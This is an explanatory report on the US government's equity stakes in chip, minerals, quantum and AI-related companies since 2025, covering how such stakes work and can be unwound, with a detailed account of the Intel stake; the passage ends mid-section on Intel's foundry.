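# Government equity stakes in AI and technology companies, and whether they can be unwound

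## What does it mean for a government to own part of a company?

A government equity stake is a state's ownership of shares in a company. Like a private investor's shares, they carry a claim on the company's future profits and usually a vote in its affairs. Such stakes are common in much of the world. The United States mostly kept them for emergencies until 2025, when it began taking shares, and rights that resemble shares, in makers of chips, magnets and quantum computers. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, a note from the investment bank Jefferies, counts 37 such deals. The largest is a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel. President Trump has also reportedly discussed stakes in AI companies with the industry, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

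Whether a government can unwind a stake depends a good deal on what it holds. Some arrangements called "stakes" involve no ownership.

### What a government can hold

The ordinary form of ownership is the common share. Its holders elect the board of directors, vote on some large decisions such as takeovers, and may receive dividends (payments out of profit). In the simplest case, a government with 10% of a company's common shares owns a tenth of the company and has a tenth of the claim on its profits and assets, according to *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the company goes bankrupt, though, common shareholders are paid last, after lenders, and may get nothing.

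A tenth of the votes rarely decides anything alone, but it can be the largest single block in a company with thousands of small owners. A government can also promise to limit how it uses its votes. In a passive stake, such as the Intel holding, the government has no board seat and votes wholly or mostly with the company's board. It shares in the company's financial gains and losses but has very little control.

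Preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders, both in dividends and in a bankruptcy. How much control they have depends on the terms of their shares. Small investors buy preferred shares on standard terms, and *Stocks*, the US securities regulator's (SEC's) page for them, describes preferred holders as usually having no vote. A large investor who negotiates directly with a company can ask for a director or a veto over mergers. *A Strategic Investor* (Moyer, 2026), a paper for a defence-procurement symposium, describes preferred holders as often having more influence than common holders, including board seats.

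The US Defense Department asked for neither when it bought $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, in July 2025. It relied instead on covenants, binding promises in the contract. MP Materials has to build or expand particular plants and avoid dealing with prohibited countries and customers. If it breaks these promises, the Department can demand immediate repayment of its loans to the company. The preferred shares give the Department some protection if the company struggles, and it can convert them into common shares to get a full share of the gains if the company prospers.

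A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $30, the holder can buy at $20 and gain $10 a share. If the shares fall to $15, the holder can leave the warrant unused and lose nothing. Until the holder uses it, a warrant normally brings no dividends or votes. Governments like to attach warrants to loans because, as Datta explains in *Evaluating a new tool*, a lender can lose everything but can never earn more than the interest. When the US government backed the carmaker Chrysler's borrowing in 1980, it took warrants and made about $300 million on them.

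A golden share is a special share, or an equivalent contract, that lets a government veto certain company decisions whatever its financial holding. Britain's Thatcher government introduced the term in the 1980s, when it wanted to sell state companies but keep some say in them (Hult, 2025, *With his ‘golden share’ in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism*). Moyer describes an extreme version that overrides any decision put to the board, but real ones tend to be narrower. The British government's special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce pays no dividend and carries no vote at shareholder meetings. However, the company needs the government's consent to sell its nuclear propulsion business or a material part of the group's assets, or to change the rule that caps any one foreign holder at 15% of the votes. Other golden shares let a government appoint directors, and Trump used one to appoint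 a director of U.S. Steel (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

Revenue-sharing deals give the government no ownership, so it gets no vote and no claim on a company's assets. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government part of their revenue from sales to China in exchange for permission to export. Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*, a trade-press article, reports that Nvidia's share is 25%. Because the share is of revenue rather than profit, the company owes it on each sale, even in a year when it loses money overall. The government's leverage is the export permission, which it could withdraw. It has no stake to sell, so the arrangement ends when the permission or the exports end.

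### Dilution

When a government buys newly created shares from a company, the other shareholders' percentages shrink, which is called dilution. Buying existing shares from another investor doesn't cause dilution, because the number of shares stays the same. Warrants and convertible shares cause dilution later, when they are exercised or converted.

An invented chipmaker called Ostler has 900 million shares worth $20 each, so the company is worth $18 billion. A pension fund owns 90 million of the shares. The state pays Ostler $2 billion for 100 million new shares and also receives a warrant to buy 50 million more at $20 each. Some years later, the share price reaches $30 and the state uses the warrant.

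| Owner | Before | After the purchase | After the warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | 90m (10%) | 90m (9%) | 90m (8.6%) |
| Other private owners | 810m (90%) | 810m (81%) | 810m (77.1%) |
| State | none | 100m (10%) | 150m (14.3%) |
| All shares | 900m | 1,000m | 1,050m |

The pension fund has sold no shares, but its stake in the company has fallen from 10% to 8.6%. Whether the fund is poorer depends on the price the state paid. At $20 a share, the state's purchase brought Ostler $2 billion in cash, which made it a $20 billion company with a billion shares, each still worth $20. Had the state paid nothing for its 100 million shares, Ostler would have been worth $18 billion, each of its billion shares would have been worth $18, and the fund would have lost $180 million. The warrant does cost the fund something, because it lets the state buy shares at $20 when other investors would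 pay $30. The state's $1 billion raises Ostler's value from $30 billion to $31 billion, or about $29.52 for each of its 1,050 million shares.

Voting power shifts as well. Suppose Ostler's rules require two thirds of the votes for a merger. A group of investors with 306 million shares could block one at the start, when it had 34% of the votes, but it can't now that it has 29%. For this reason, Mayer Brown's *US Government Equity and Equity-Linked Investments in Critical Minerals* (2026), a law firm's note on the American deals, advises buyers not to rely on the headline percentage and to count every warrant and convertible share as though its holder had already exercised or converted it.

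The state's stake can be diluted too. If Ostler now sold 450 million shares to private investors, the state's 14.3% would drop back to 10%. Large investors often negotiate anti-dilution clauses against part of this risk, particularly a later sale at a lower price. If the state had bought preferred shares convertible into common shares at $20, and Ostler later had to raise money at $10, a "full ratchet" clause would cut the state's conversion price to $10 as well, letting it claim twice as many common shares as before. A "weighted average" clause would lower the price only part of the way, depending on how many shares Ostler sold at $10. Either clause protects the taxpayer by diluting the other owners further, and Mayer Brown points out that this may put off the private investors the government was hoping to attract.

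### Four kinds of government owner

Governments can hold identical shares for very different reasons. A government is a rescuer when it buys into a failing company because it fears the consequences of the failure. The usual example is the American bank and car rescues of 2008–09, which Jefferies describes as emergency measures "structured for a quick exit". A rescuer at least knows roughly when to sell, which is once the company can survive without help.

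A strategic investor buys into a company because it wants something the company makes, or might one day make, to be produced at home. CSIS uses this motive to distinguish the purchases since 2025, which it calls proactive investment, from the bailouts of 2008. The distinction is less clear when a company is both important and in trouble. Even in a clear case, it is hard to say when the investment has achieved its purpose. Mayer Brown notes that mining and processing projects typically take 10 to 20 years from development to steady operation, long enough for a government's priorities to change more than once.

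A diversified fund holds pieces of many companies, normally for the long-term return. Most sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) work this way. The fund can sell its stake in any one company on an ordinary trading day without anyone seeing a change of policy, though the fund as a whole may have no planned end. Datta insists on separating diversified investing from strategic investing, which needs large bets on a few companies and should stop once they have served their purpose. Some funds mix the two. Britain's £500 million AI venture fund, launched in 2026, backs a range of start-ups, but it aims to reduce dependence on foreign AI.

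A full owner holds all the shares, chooses the board, keeps any profit and bears any loss. When a state takes over a private company in this way, this is called nationalisation. Commentators also use the word more loosely. In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) raised the question about a company that a Japanese steelmaker was buying outright. US Steel was not nationalised in the plain sense, because its profits go to the Japanese owner. But a broad enough veto can give a government the part of ownership it cares about most without the government having to buy the company.

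Rolls-Royce has been at both ends of this range. An old list in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, shows that the state held all 30 million ordinary shares of Rolls-Royce (1971) Limited under a 1971 Act. Today the state holds just the one special share.

### What it takes to unwind a stake

Unwinding a government's position in a company means selling its shares, ending any special rights, and ending the expectation that the state will support the company. Exit means only selling the shares, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Ostler can illustrate the difference.

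Suppose the state holds a golden share in Ostler as well as its 150 million ordinary shares. The golden share lets it block the closure of Ostler's domestic factories or the company's sale to a foreign buyer. In the eighth year, the state sells all its ordinary shares on the stock market, giving up its dividends and votes. It keeps the golden share, so it can still block a factory closure or a foreign sale, even though newspapers report that the government is out.

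But if a German company now offers to buy Ostler, it still needs the government's approval. The veto is a separate right in the company's charter, so selling the 150 million shares doesn't affect it. The state can't sell the veto as it can the shares, because there is no market for it. When a member of the British Parliament asked in 2003 what the government's golden shares were worth, the Treasury replied that it had no market value to give because the holdings were not tradeable (Hansard, 2003).

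A golden share ends when it expires, the government gives it up, or a court strikes it down. Many have no expiry date. By November 1998 the British government had issued 51 golden shares in its privatisations and still held 20. Hansard (1998) lists at least eight of those as having no time limit.

A veto share can be the easiest kind of government stake to unwind legally. The British government can redeem its Rolls-Royce share at face value whenever it likes, without finding a buyer or disturbing the market. But ministers have little reason to give up a veto. Keeping it costs the treasury nothing and giving it up earns nothing, while a minister who gives it up will get the blame if a foreign owner later shuts a factory. The company's owners bear the cost of keeping it. Mayer Brown warns that consent rights can delay a deal by weeks or months even when the government ends up agreeing, and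 a buyer who expects that delay will offer less.

Suppose that in the twelfth year the state gives up its veto, leaving it with no shares or rights in Ostler. Ostler is still the only domestic maker of a chip that the army needs, so banks expect the state to rescue it if necessary. They lend to it at 5%, while an equally strong company that the state wouldn't rescue pays 6%. This saves Ostler $100 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Investors' belief that the state will rescue a company, even though no official has promised to, is called an implicit guarantee.

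The state cannot formally cancel the expectation that it will rescue a company. A minister can announce that there will be no rescue, but banks know that whoever is in office when the factory is about to close will make the decision. Moyer gives two reasons why a government that owns shares tends to keep funding a weak company, which are to avoid booking a loss on its investment and to avoid a national security problem. Selling the shares removes only the first reason, because the jobs and the army's chips matter just as much after the sale.

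Some of Ostler's lenders probably expected a rescue even before the state bought its stake, and the purchase made them surer. CSIS lists this effect among the advantages of government stakes, which signal to private investors that a company is a strategic asset. Selling the shares later does not clearly signal the opposite. The lenders would change their minds if a second domestic supplier emerged, so that the country could withstand Ostler's failure, or if they saw the government let a similar company fail. A treasury cannot schedule either of these events as it can a share sale.

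A government could give up its veto first and hold its shares for decades. A veto lowers what buyers will pay for the shares, while the hope of a government rescue raises it, so a treasury that is about to sell has some reason not to deny that hope too firmly.

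## What has the US government bought since 2025?

No federal agency publishes a list of the companies the US government partly owns, but by late October 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had counted 43 deals since Trump's second term began. The deals put about $30 billion into shares or warrants in more than 40 companies, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Intel accounts for about $8.9 billion of that. The other companies include rare-earth miners and makers of quantum computers. The government also took 35% of a firm competing for oil business in Venezuela.

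### Why the counts differ

In the same week, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the total at 40. In *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, Ehsan (2026) traces the gap between the Council's count and Cato's to purchases by the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the US government's development bank. The Council includes these purchases, but Cato leaves them out because Congress expressly allowed the DFC in 2018 to buy minority stakes.

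The two think tanks also count different things. The Council counts deals, while the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts each company once. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries agreed three times in 2026 to give the government shares, but it adds only one to Cato's total. The dashboard includes the US Steel golden share and warrants that the government hasn't used, but excludes stakes in a single project or joint venture.

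A bigger uncertainty is how many of the deals are final. After signing a letter of intent, the agency still has to examine the company and approve the award before the agreement is binding. Between May and October 2026 the Commerce Department signed 20 such letters with 19 companies. At least one has become a final award, for GlobalFoundries' quantum work, announced on 8 September (Department of Commerce, 2026). So the government may not yet own any stake in as many as 18 of Cato's 40 companies. The letters account for a much smaller share of the money, about $3.3 billion, or roughly a ninth of the Council's total.

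An early edition of the Council on Foreign Relations' online tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, gave a sum that the government "has invested". By July the researchers had changed this to the more careful wording of investments the government "has announced".

### Agencies and sectors

The fullest breakdown by agency dates from 30 July 2026, when Hillman, who runs the Council's tracker, listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion.

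| Agency | Deals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 24 | Intel, xLight, the quantum companies |
| Defense | 7 | MP Materials, Trilogy Metals |
| Development Finance Corporation | 6 | minerals, energy and infrastructure |
| Energy | 2 | Lithium Americas |

The rows add up to 39, presumably because deals shared by two agencies are counted twice. Vulcan Elements, a start-up that makes rare-earth magnets, received a $620 million loan from the Defense Department, which took warrants, and $50 million from Commerce in exchange for shares of equal value, according to the Washington Examiner's *List*. The Treasury holds the US Steel golden share.

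Jefferies estimates that semiconductors and critical minerals make up more than 80% of the value, with quantum computing and energy well behind. The mix of deals has changed quickly. In April 2026, nine of the 16 deals the Council on Foreign Relations had found were in critical minerals, according to its *How the Government Invests*. Most of the deals added since then have been research awards to technology companies, typically for about $100 million each, far less than the Intel deal.

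Some of the warrants are unusual. The Defense Department can buy another 3.75% of Trilogy Metals, a mining company, for one cent a share at any time over ten years. At that price, the warrant is worth nearly as much as the shares themselves. The government also has a five-year option on 20% of the nuclear company Westinghouse, and can force it to list on the stock market if its value passes $30 billion. A listing would make the government's stake much easier to sell.

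### Quantum computers, chips and AI

On 21 May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine companies that work on quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of matter. IBM would receive $1 billion for a new subsidiary making superconducting wafers, and GlobalFoundries $375 million for a quantum chip factory. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum would get $100 million each, Rigetti up to $100 million and Diraq up to $38 million. In return, each company would have to give the Department a non-controlling minority stake.

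The seven smaller recipients are pursuing five rival ways to build a quantum computer: neutral atoms, superconducting circuits, light, trapped ions and the spin of particles in silicon. Bill Frauenhofer, the official in charge, calls this a portfolio approach, and it does look more like venture capital than the purchase of a strategic supplier. If one design wins, some of the other companies will probably be worth little. Venture funds routinely write off such losses, but a government may find that harder after calling the whole field essential to national security.

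In July, the Department of Commerce signed letters with seven companies for $874 million of research into chips and materials for AI and other advanced computing. GlobalFoundries is in this group too, and would get up to $300 million to build optical links next to AI processors. Kepler would get up to $245 million to develop a new kind of memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million to develop a way to stack and connect chips. Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA Semiconductors and Aeluma would get between $30 million and $75 million each.

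Four more letters followed on 22 October, for up to $389 million in total. Two of the companies, Helion ($175 million) and Commonwealth Fusion Systems ($85 million), are best known for trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Helion wants chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses its fusion machines need (Stiffler, 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*). Vertical Semiconductor and Sibelco would get the rest. The government would get non-voting stakes in all four companies.

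In October, GlobalFoundries in effect traded shares to the US government for access to Japanese money. Under a US–Japan plan, Japan will provide up to $21 billion to finance two of the company's factories in New York state, and the Commerce Department will receive about 4% of the company. Its chief executive said this would raise the government's holding from about 3% to about 7%.

Three other research awards are already final, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. They include $150 million for the start-up xLight, which is trying to use a particle accelerator to produce the extreme ultraviolet light that manufacturers use to print the finest circuits on chips. xLight should test a prototype in 2028. I-Pulse received $250 million to develop chips for harsh environments.

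The largest of the three awards, $500 million, went to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chipmaking materials. Commerce gets a non-voting stake in the company and royalties when SandboxAQ licenses its formulas to manufacturers, according to Quantum Computing Report, a trade publication.

Politico reported on 16 October that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was seeking a stake in an air-traffic AI company. The FAA regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. If the deal goes ahead, the agency could own part of a company whose product it would also have to judge for safety.

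### The MP Materials package

The Defense Department bought $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials in a deal that also included a warrant, a loan and a promise to buy the company's products. The preferred shares pay a 7% dividend and convert into common shares at $30.03 each. The warrant covers another 11.2 million common shares at the same price. If the Department converted all its preferred shares and exercised the full warrant, it would own about 24.5 million common shares.

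The Department's promise to buy magnets may be worth more to MP Materials than the shares. For ten years, the Department must buy all the magnets covered by the deal at or above a fixed price floor. If the floor were $100 a kilogram and the market price were $60, for example, the company would still receive $100, and the Department would pay the extra $40. Jefferies says the deal guarantees the company a minimum level of annual earnings.

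Supporters can point to China, which controls most of the steps from ore to finished magnet (Crebo-Rediker, 2026, *The Shareholder State*). A newcomer can't easily survive if the dominant producer can push prices below the newcomer's costs, and a government stake alone wouldn't protect it. Critics reply that taxpayers are overpaying. In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, Lincicome (2026) estimates that the price floor is well above the market rate, and reports that hedge funds have been betting against MP Materials' shares because they think politics is holding up the price.

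The package also makes any profit on the shares hard to interpret. Investors value MP Materials partly for earnings that the Department guarantees, so part of any gain on the Department's shares would be taxpayers' own money coming back. Selling the shares wouldn't end the arrangement, since the Department would still have to buy the magnets for the rest of the ten years.

### The cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

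The government takes a share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China, which gives it income without ownership. The share was originally 15% for both companies, according to Octagon AI, a market-research site. In January 2026, the administration set a 25% rate for Nvidia as a condition for letting it sell the H200, an advanced AI chip that export rules had kept out of China, according to WTOP's *Donald Trump Stocks* (2025), a list of the president's holdings that the broadcaster has since updated.

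If Nvidia sold $4 billion of H200s to China in a year, the government would collect $1 billion. A shareholder with 10% of Nvidia would receive that much only if the company paid out $10 billion in dividends. Cato's count does not include the arrangement, because it gives the government no stake in either company.

Some earlier CHIPS Act awards gave the government a more limited claim on companies. By July 2025, Commerce had negotiated "upside-sharing" agreements for 27 of 40 projects, under which companies give up part of their profits above a set level. According to GAO, Commerce intended the agreements to discourage companies from understating their expected profits to get larger grants, rather than to raise money. Commerce has since removed the agreements from two projects and revised the agreement for a third.

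### What the public cannot see

Roytburg (2026) found in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that there is no single list of the government's holdings. A Treasury spokesperson told her that agencies report their stakes "in different ways" depending on the law behind each one. The main terms of the Intel deal are public because listed companies have to file important contracts with the SEC. Vulcan Elements and xLight aren't listed, so they have no such filings.

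GAO examined the Commerce Department's award documents but published few of the terms. It reported that USA Rare Earth gave Commerce $277 million of shares for a grant of the same size, and warrants worth about $302 million alongside a $1.3 billion loan. It withheld the details for xLight, SandboxAQ, I-Pulse, Vulcan Elements and Crucible Metals as proprietary. Commerce also amended an existing award to obtain a warrant from a company whose name GAO withheld.

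Without the purchase terms, outsiders can't tell whether the government paid a fair price, or whether it gets one when it sells. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because published terms can reveal a company's valuation to its rivals. Private investors in start-ups rarely publish theirs, but they aren't spending public money. This is a greater concern where officials or their families have connections to a company. According to Lincicome, Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm is one of Vulcan Elements' backers.

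The stakes bought since 2025 have no equivalent of the oversight Congress set up for TARP, the 2008 rescue fund. TARP had its own inspector general, who filed quarterly reports, as well as an oversight panel and regular GAO audits. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't being told what companies did with the money.

### Returns outside Intel

Many of the holdings have no measurable return yet, because the companies aren't listed or the government hasn't received its shares. Returns on the listed holdings varied widely by August 2026. Jefferies found that MP Materials shares had risen more than 60% since its deal, while Lithium Americas shares had fallen by about half. Shares in the quantum companies had fallen slightly, but only weeks had passed since their announcements.

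Jefferies argues that the structure of the deals explains the difference. MP Materials got guaranteed income, whereas investors saw the Lithium Americas deal mainly as dilution. That is plausible, but two companies are only limited evidence, and lithium and rare earths have different markets. A fall in the share price also isn't necessarily an equal loss for the taxpayer, because the Energy Department got its stake in Lithium Americas by renegotiating an old loan rather than buying shares at the market price.

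Lincicome concluded in August that the government's picks, excluding Intel, had returned little and that several traded below the price it had paid. Before the November midterm elections, market strategists told Fortune (2026) that scrutiny from Congress and the courts could undo much of the gains in government-backed stocks.

By Ehsan's calculation, the government's Intel shares were worth about $40.6 billion on 27 October 2026, a paper gain of almost $32 billion. The gain alone is more than the roughly $21 billion the government had committed to all the other companies together.

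## How does the US government's stake in Intel work?

The government bought its Intel shares with money it had already promised the company. In 2024 Intel won a CHIPS Act grant for new American factories. It also had an award under Secure Enclave, a programme to supply secure chips to the Defense Department. By August 2025 Intel had received only $2.2 billion. On 22 August Intel announced that it would issue 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department in return for the remaining $8.9 billion.

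### The shares and the money

Intel described the terms in a *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that listed companies file with the SEC after important events. The payment has two parts, at slightly different prices.

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grant | $5.695bn | 274.6m | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175bn | 158.7m | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870bn | 433.3m | $20.47 |

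The Commerce Department received the first batch of shares on 27 August 2025, when Intel got the full $5.695 billion. A third party holds the second batch in escrow and releases one share for each $20 the government pays Intel under the Secure Enclave program.

If Secure Enclave ends before the government has paid everything, the government gets half of the shares left in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the other half. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments. Suppose $1 billion remains unpaid. The government could pay it and receive 50 million shares, or pay nothing and still receive 25 million. Considering only the shares, paying is better only if Intel trades above $40. The government would also lose the chips, which makes this a poor way to save money, but the terms leave Intel in a weak position if a future administration wants to cut the programme.

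In June 2026, 143 million shares were still in escrow, according to Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for a share sale that August. So Intel had received only about $315 million of the $3.2 billion, and the government owned about 290 million shares outright, or 5.8% of Intel's outstanding shares. Even with the escrowed shares, the government's stake has shrunk to about 8%, because Intel has issued many shares to other investors, including 210.5 million in the August sale. Press reports usually still call it a tenth of Intel.

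The government paid less per share than private investors did. Four days before the government's deal, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to buy 86,956,522 Intel shares for $2 billion, or $23 each (Intel, 2025). At that price, the government's shares would have cost $1.1 billion more.

### What Intel no longer has to do

In exchange for the shares, Commerce dropped most of the conditions attached to the grant. The old agreement required Intel to reach project milestones to receive its payments, follow certain workforce policies, and share part of its cash flow with the government if a project did better than expected. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, lists these among the terms Commerce removed after Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Commerce also gave up its right to claw back the first $2.2 billion.

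Some conditions remain. Intel can't spend CHIPS Act money on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign organisations. Commerce can seek repayment if Intel breaks these rules.

The government's claim used to be tied to particular factories and is now on the company as a whole, so its interest as a shareholder can conflict with its aim of getting factories built. If Intel cancelled an unprofitable plant, its share price might well rise, and the government would gain as a shareholder but lose the factory it had wanted to fund. Under the old terms, Intel could have lost its next payment for missing a milestone.

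### Votes and the foundry warrant

The stake is passive, and Commerce has no right to inside information. Commerce must vote for the directors the board nominates and the proposals the board recommends, and against any others. This strengthens Intel's management against its critics. If Commerce votes 6% of the shares for the board, for instance, shareholders who want different directors need about 53% of everyone else's votes to win, assuming everyone votes.

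Commerce can, however, vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement, or that would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. A shareholder proposal to leave Secure Enclave would clearly qualify. The wording is loose enough that officials might also try to apply it to a merger they disliked.

The government also has a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for Intel and for outside customers, falls below 51%. The warrant expires in August 2030. Intel can sell more than 49% of the foundry before then, but doing so would let the government use the warrant.

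That cost depends on Intel's share price. If the government exercises the warrant, Intel must pay the difference between the market price and $20 on each share, in cash or new shares, at its choice. That would have been about $1.2 billion at $25, close to the market price when Intel signed, and would be about $9 billion at the late-November 2026 price of $57.40. At $20 or below, Intel would owe nothing. The warrant is therefore a strong deterrent when Intel is doing well but a weak one when its shares have collapsed, which is when Intel would be most tempted to sell a loss-making factory business. A golden share would have let the government block a sale.

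### When the government can sell

Commerce couldn't sell any of its shares before 27 August 2026 unless Intel agreed. Since then it has been able to sell the shares it owns outright, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks spread the shares among many buyers. Government auctions also count as such offerings, according to Intel's January *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). These rules stop the government from selling the whole block to one buyer, such as a rival chipmaker, or selling a few shares each day on the stock exchange.

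Intel has already registered the government's shares for resale, so the paperwork is largely done. It must cooperate with up to two underwritten offerings in any 12-month period. Intel warns buyers that if a misleading statement caused them a loss, they would probably be unable to sue the Department or its officials, because both are largely exempt from the federal securities laws. This unusual restriction may reduce what buyers are willing to pay.

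The agreement neither requires a sale nor sets a date for one. Three months after the ban ended, TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the government still held 433 million shares.

Intel listed other ways the arrangement could change. A court or Congress could find all or part of it unauthorised, and Commerce can amend the terms on its own to comply with a later federal law. The agreement binds only Commerce, so other agencies can still challenge it. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it worried that other governments might treat it differently. It also worried that agencies giving it other grants might ask for shares too.

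### How the deal was made

In early August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on 11 August to defend himself. Trump later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel at that meeting and that Tan had agreed to consider it. The government had leverage because it had paused Intel's remaining CHIPS Act payments in March, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

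In November 2026, Noah Shachtman of WIRED described court documents covering what happened next, and *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises them. About a week after the meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, phoned Intel and offered to release the grants in exchange for roughly a tenth of the company. According to Intel's notes of a later call with its chief financial officer, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and added that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday.

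Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse. But according to a summary prepared for the directors, he also said that refusing would have consequences he couldn't predict, and he encouraged them to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. The board's minutes record that the proposed terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company". Two days later the directors approved the deal, and Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion.

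The documents came out in a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, who alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. On 10 December 2026, a judge will hear Intel's request to dismiss the case.

Intel's notes are good evidence of what Shapiro said, because employees wrote them at the time for internal use. But they give only Intel's side, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to WIRED. The phrase "in their current form" is consistent with both accounts, since a board might write it before either bargaining or giving in. Intel's filings confirm that $5.695 billion arrived within five days of signing, but not whether Commerce had offered that from the start. Intel says it won better conditions, but the size of the stake seems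 hardly to have changed, from roughly a tenth in the first offer to 9.9% in the final deal.

Whether taxpayers got the shares for free depends on what would otherwise have happened to the grants. If the government would have paid them anyway, it paid nothing extra for the shares, though it gave up some grant conditions. If it could lawfully have kept the money, the shares cost $8.9 billion.

### What the stake has been worth

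The value of the holding has changed by tens of billions of dollars within months.

| Date | Intel share price | Value of 433.3m shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9bn |
| 23 January 2026 | $45.07 | $19.5bn |
| 10 August 2026 | $97.52 | $42.3bn |
| 30 October 2026 | $65.76 | $28.5bn |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9bn |

Intel's share price peaked in late June 2026, after rising more than sixfold in 10 months, according to Lincicome. That would have made the government's stake worth perhaps $60 billion. The shares then fell almost 40% between June and August, but had recovered to about $120 by the end of September, judging by the 45% fall in October reported in *Intel Is Down 45% in October, Its Worst Month Ever* (Ehsan, 2026). About half of that month's loss came on 30 October, when the price dropped almost 29% in Intel's worst day since 1974 and the government's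 stake lost about $12 billion in value. Someone who bought at the end of June had lost about 60% by early November, according to *The Investor Who Bought Intel at the End of June Is Down* (Beren, 2026).

Even so, the shares were worth 2.8 times the deal price in late November. The stake is usually valued at about $25 billion, but that includes shares the government has neither received nor paid for. If the number of shares in escrow hasn't changed much since June, the government could sell about $16.7 billion of shares for which it has paid about $6 billion, a paper gain of more than $10 billion in 15 months.

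### Why the price rose and fell

Part of the rise reflects a real recovery at Intel. The company reported flat revenue of $52.9 billion for 2025, but third-quarter revenue in 2026 was 21% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Sales of data-centre and AI chips rose 78%, the fastest growth in 15 years. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 38.2% to 43%.

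This recovery is hard to separate from the boom in chips for AI. AI agents need ordinary processors as well as specialised AI chips, and Tan says his immediate priority is to make enough server processors to meet demand. A company that can sell all the server chips it makes would do well even if its products hadn't improved much.

The boom also explains much of the fall. AI data centres are buying so much memory that laptops and desktops have become more expensive, and Intel expects PC shipments to fall by about 12% in 2026. It forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the roughly $17 billion analysts had expected, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). An explosion that killed two workers had also shut down an Intel factory in Israel, and other technology shares were falling that week.

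A third possible cause of the rise in Intel's share price is expected government favour, and the main evidence for it is timing. Axios' *Intel stock suffers as CEO Lip-Bu Tan calls for "time and resolve"* (2026) credits the government's and Nvidia's investments with raising the price after a period of decline. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, gives more weight to Nvidia, which invested $5 billion in mid-September 2025 and agreed to develop data-centre processors with Intel. Lincicome points to Trump's announcement in June 2026 of a deal for Intel to make chips for Apple, which added tens of billions of dollars to Intel's market value before either company had confirmed the deal.

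But Nvidia's money and any order from Apple would help Intel's business no matter who arranged them. If officials steered those companies towards Intel, as Lincicome reports, some of Intel's recovery is a result of government favour.

The Cato Institute, Lincicome's organisation, estimated that Intel's market value in August 2026 was $268 billion higher than it would have been if its share price had grown as fast as the wider semiconductor industry's over the previous year. Intel was worth about $490 billion on 10 August, so the estimate implies a value of about $220 billion if it had only kept pace with its industry.

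That comparison removes the general chip boom from the calculation but leaves in everything particular to Intel, such as better factories, new management, Nvidia's investment and political favour. Lincicome accepts that part of the $268 billion reflects Tan's turnaround, but thinks "a good chunk" is an unearned political premium. The calculation can't show how large that chunk is.

The answer also depends on the starting point. Intel's shares were low in August 2025, after years of trouble and the president's public demand that its chief executive resign. A struggling company that recovers will usually outgrow its industry for a while, with or without government help. Lincicome's article doesn't list the companies Cato used to represent the industry, and a different group could give a very different figure.

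By late November Intel's market value had fallen to about $300 billion, so most of the gap that Cato measured has probably closed, unless chip shares in general fell nearly as far. The government's holding hadn't changed, which suggests that hopes for AI demand accounted for much of the August price, though investors may also have lowered their estimate of what Washington's support is worth.

### The foundry

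The government supported Intel mainly for its foundry, the part of the company that has achieved the least so far. Intel is the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in the United States. Making them requires enormous factories, which Intel has been trying to fill by also producing chips for other companies.

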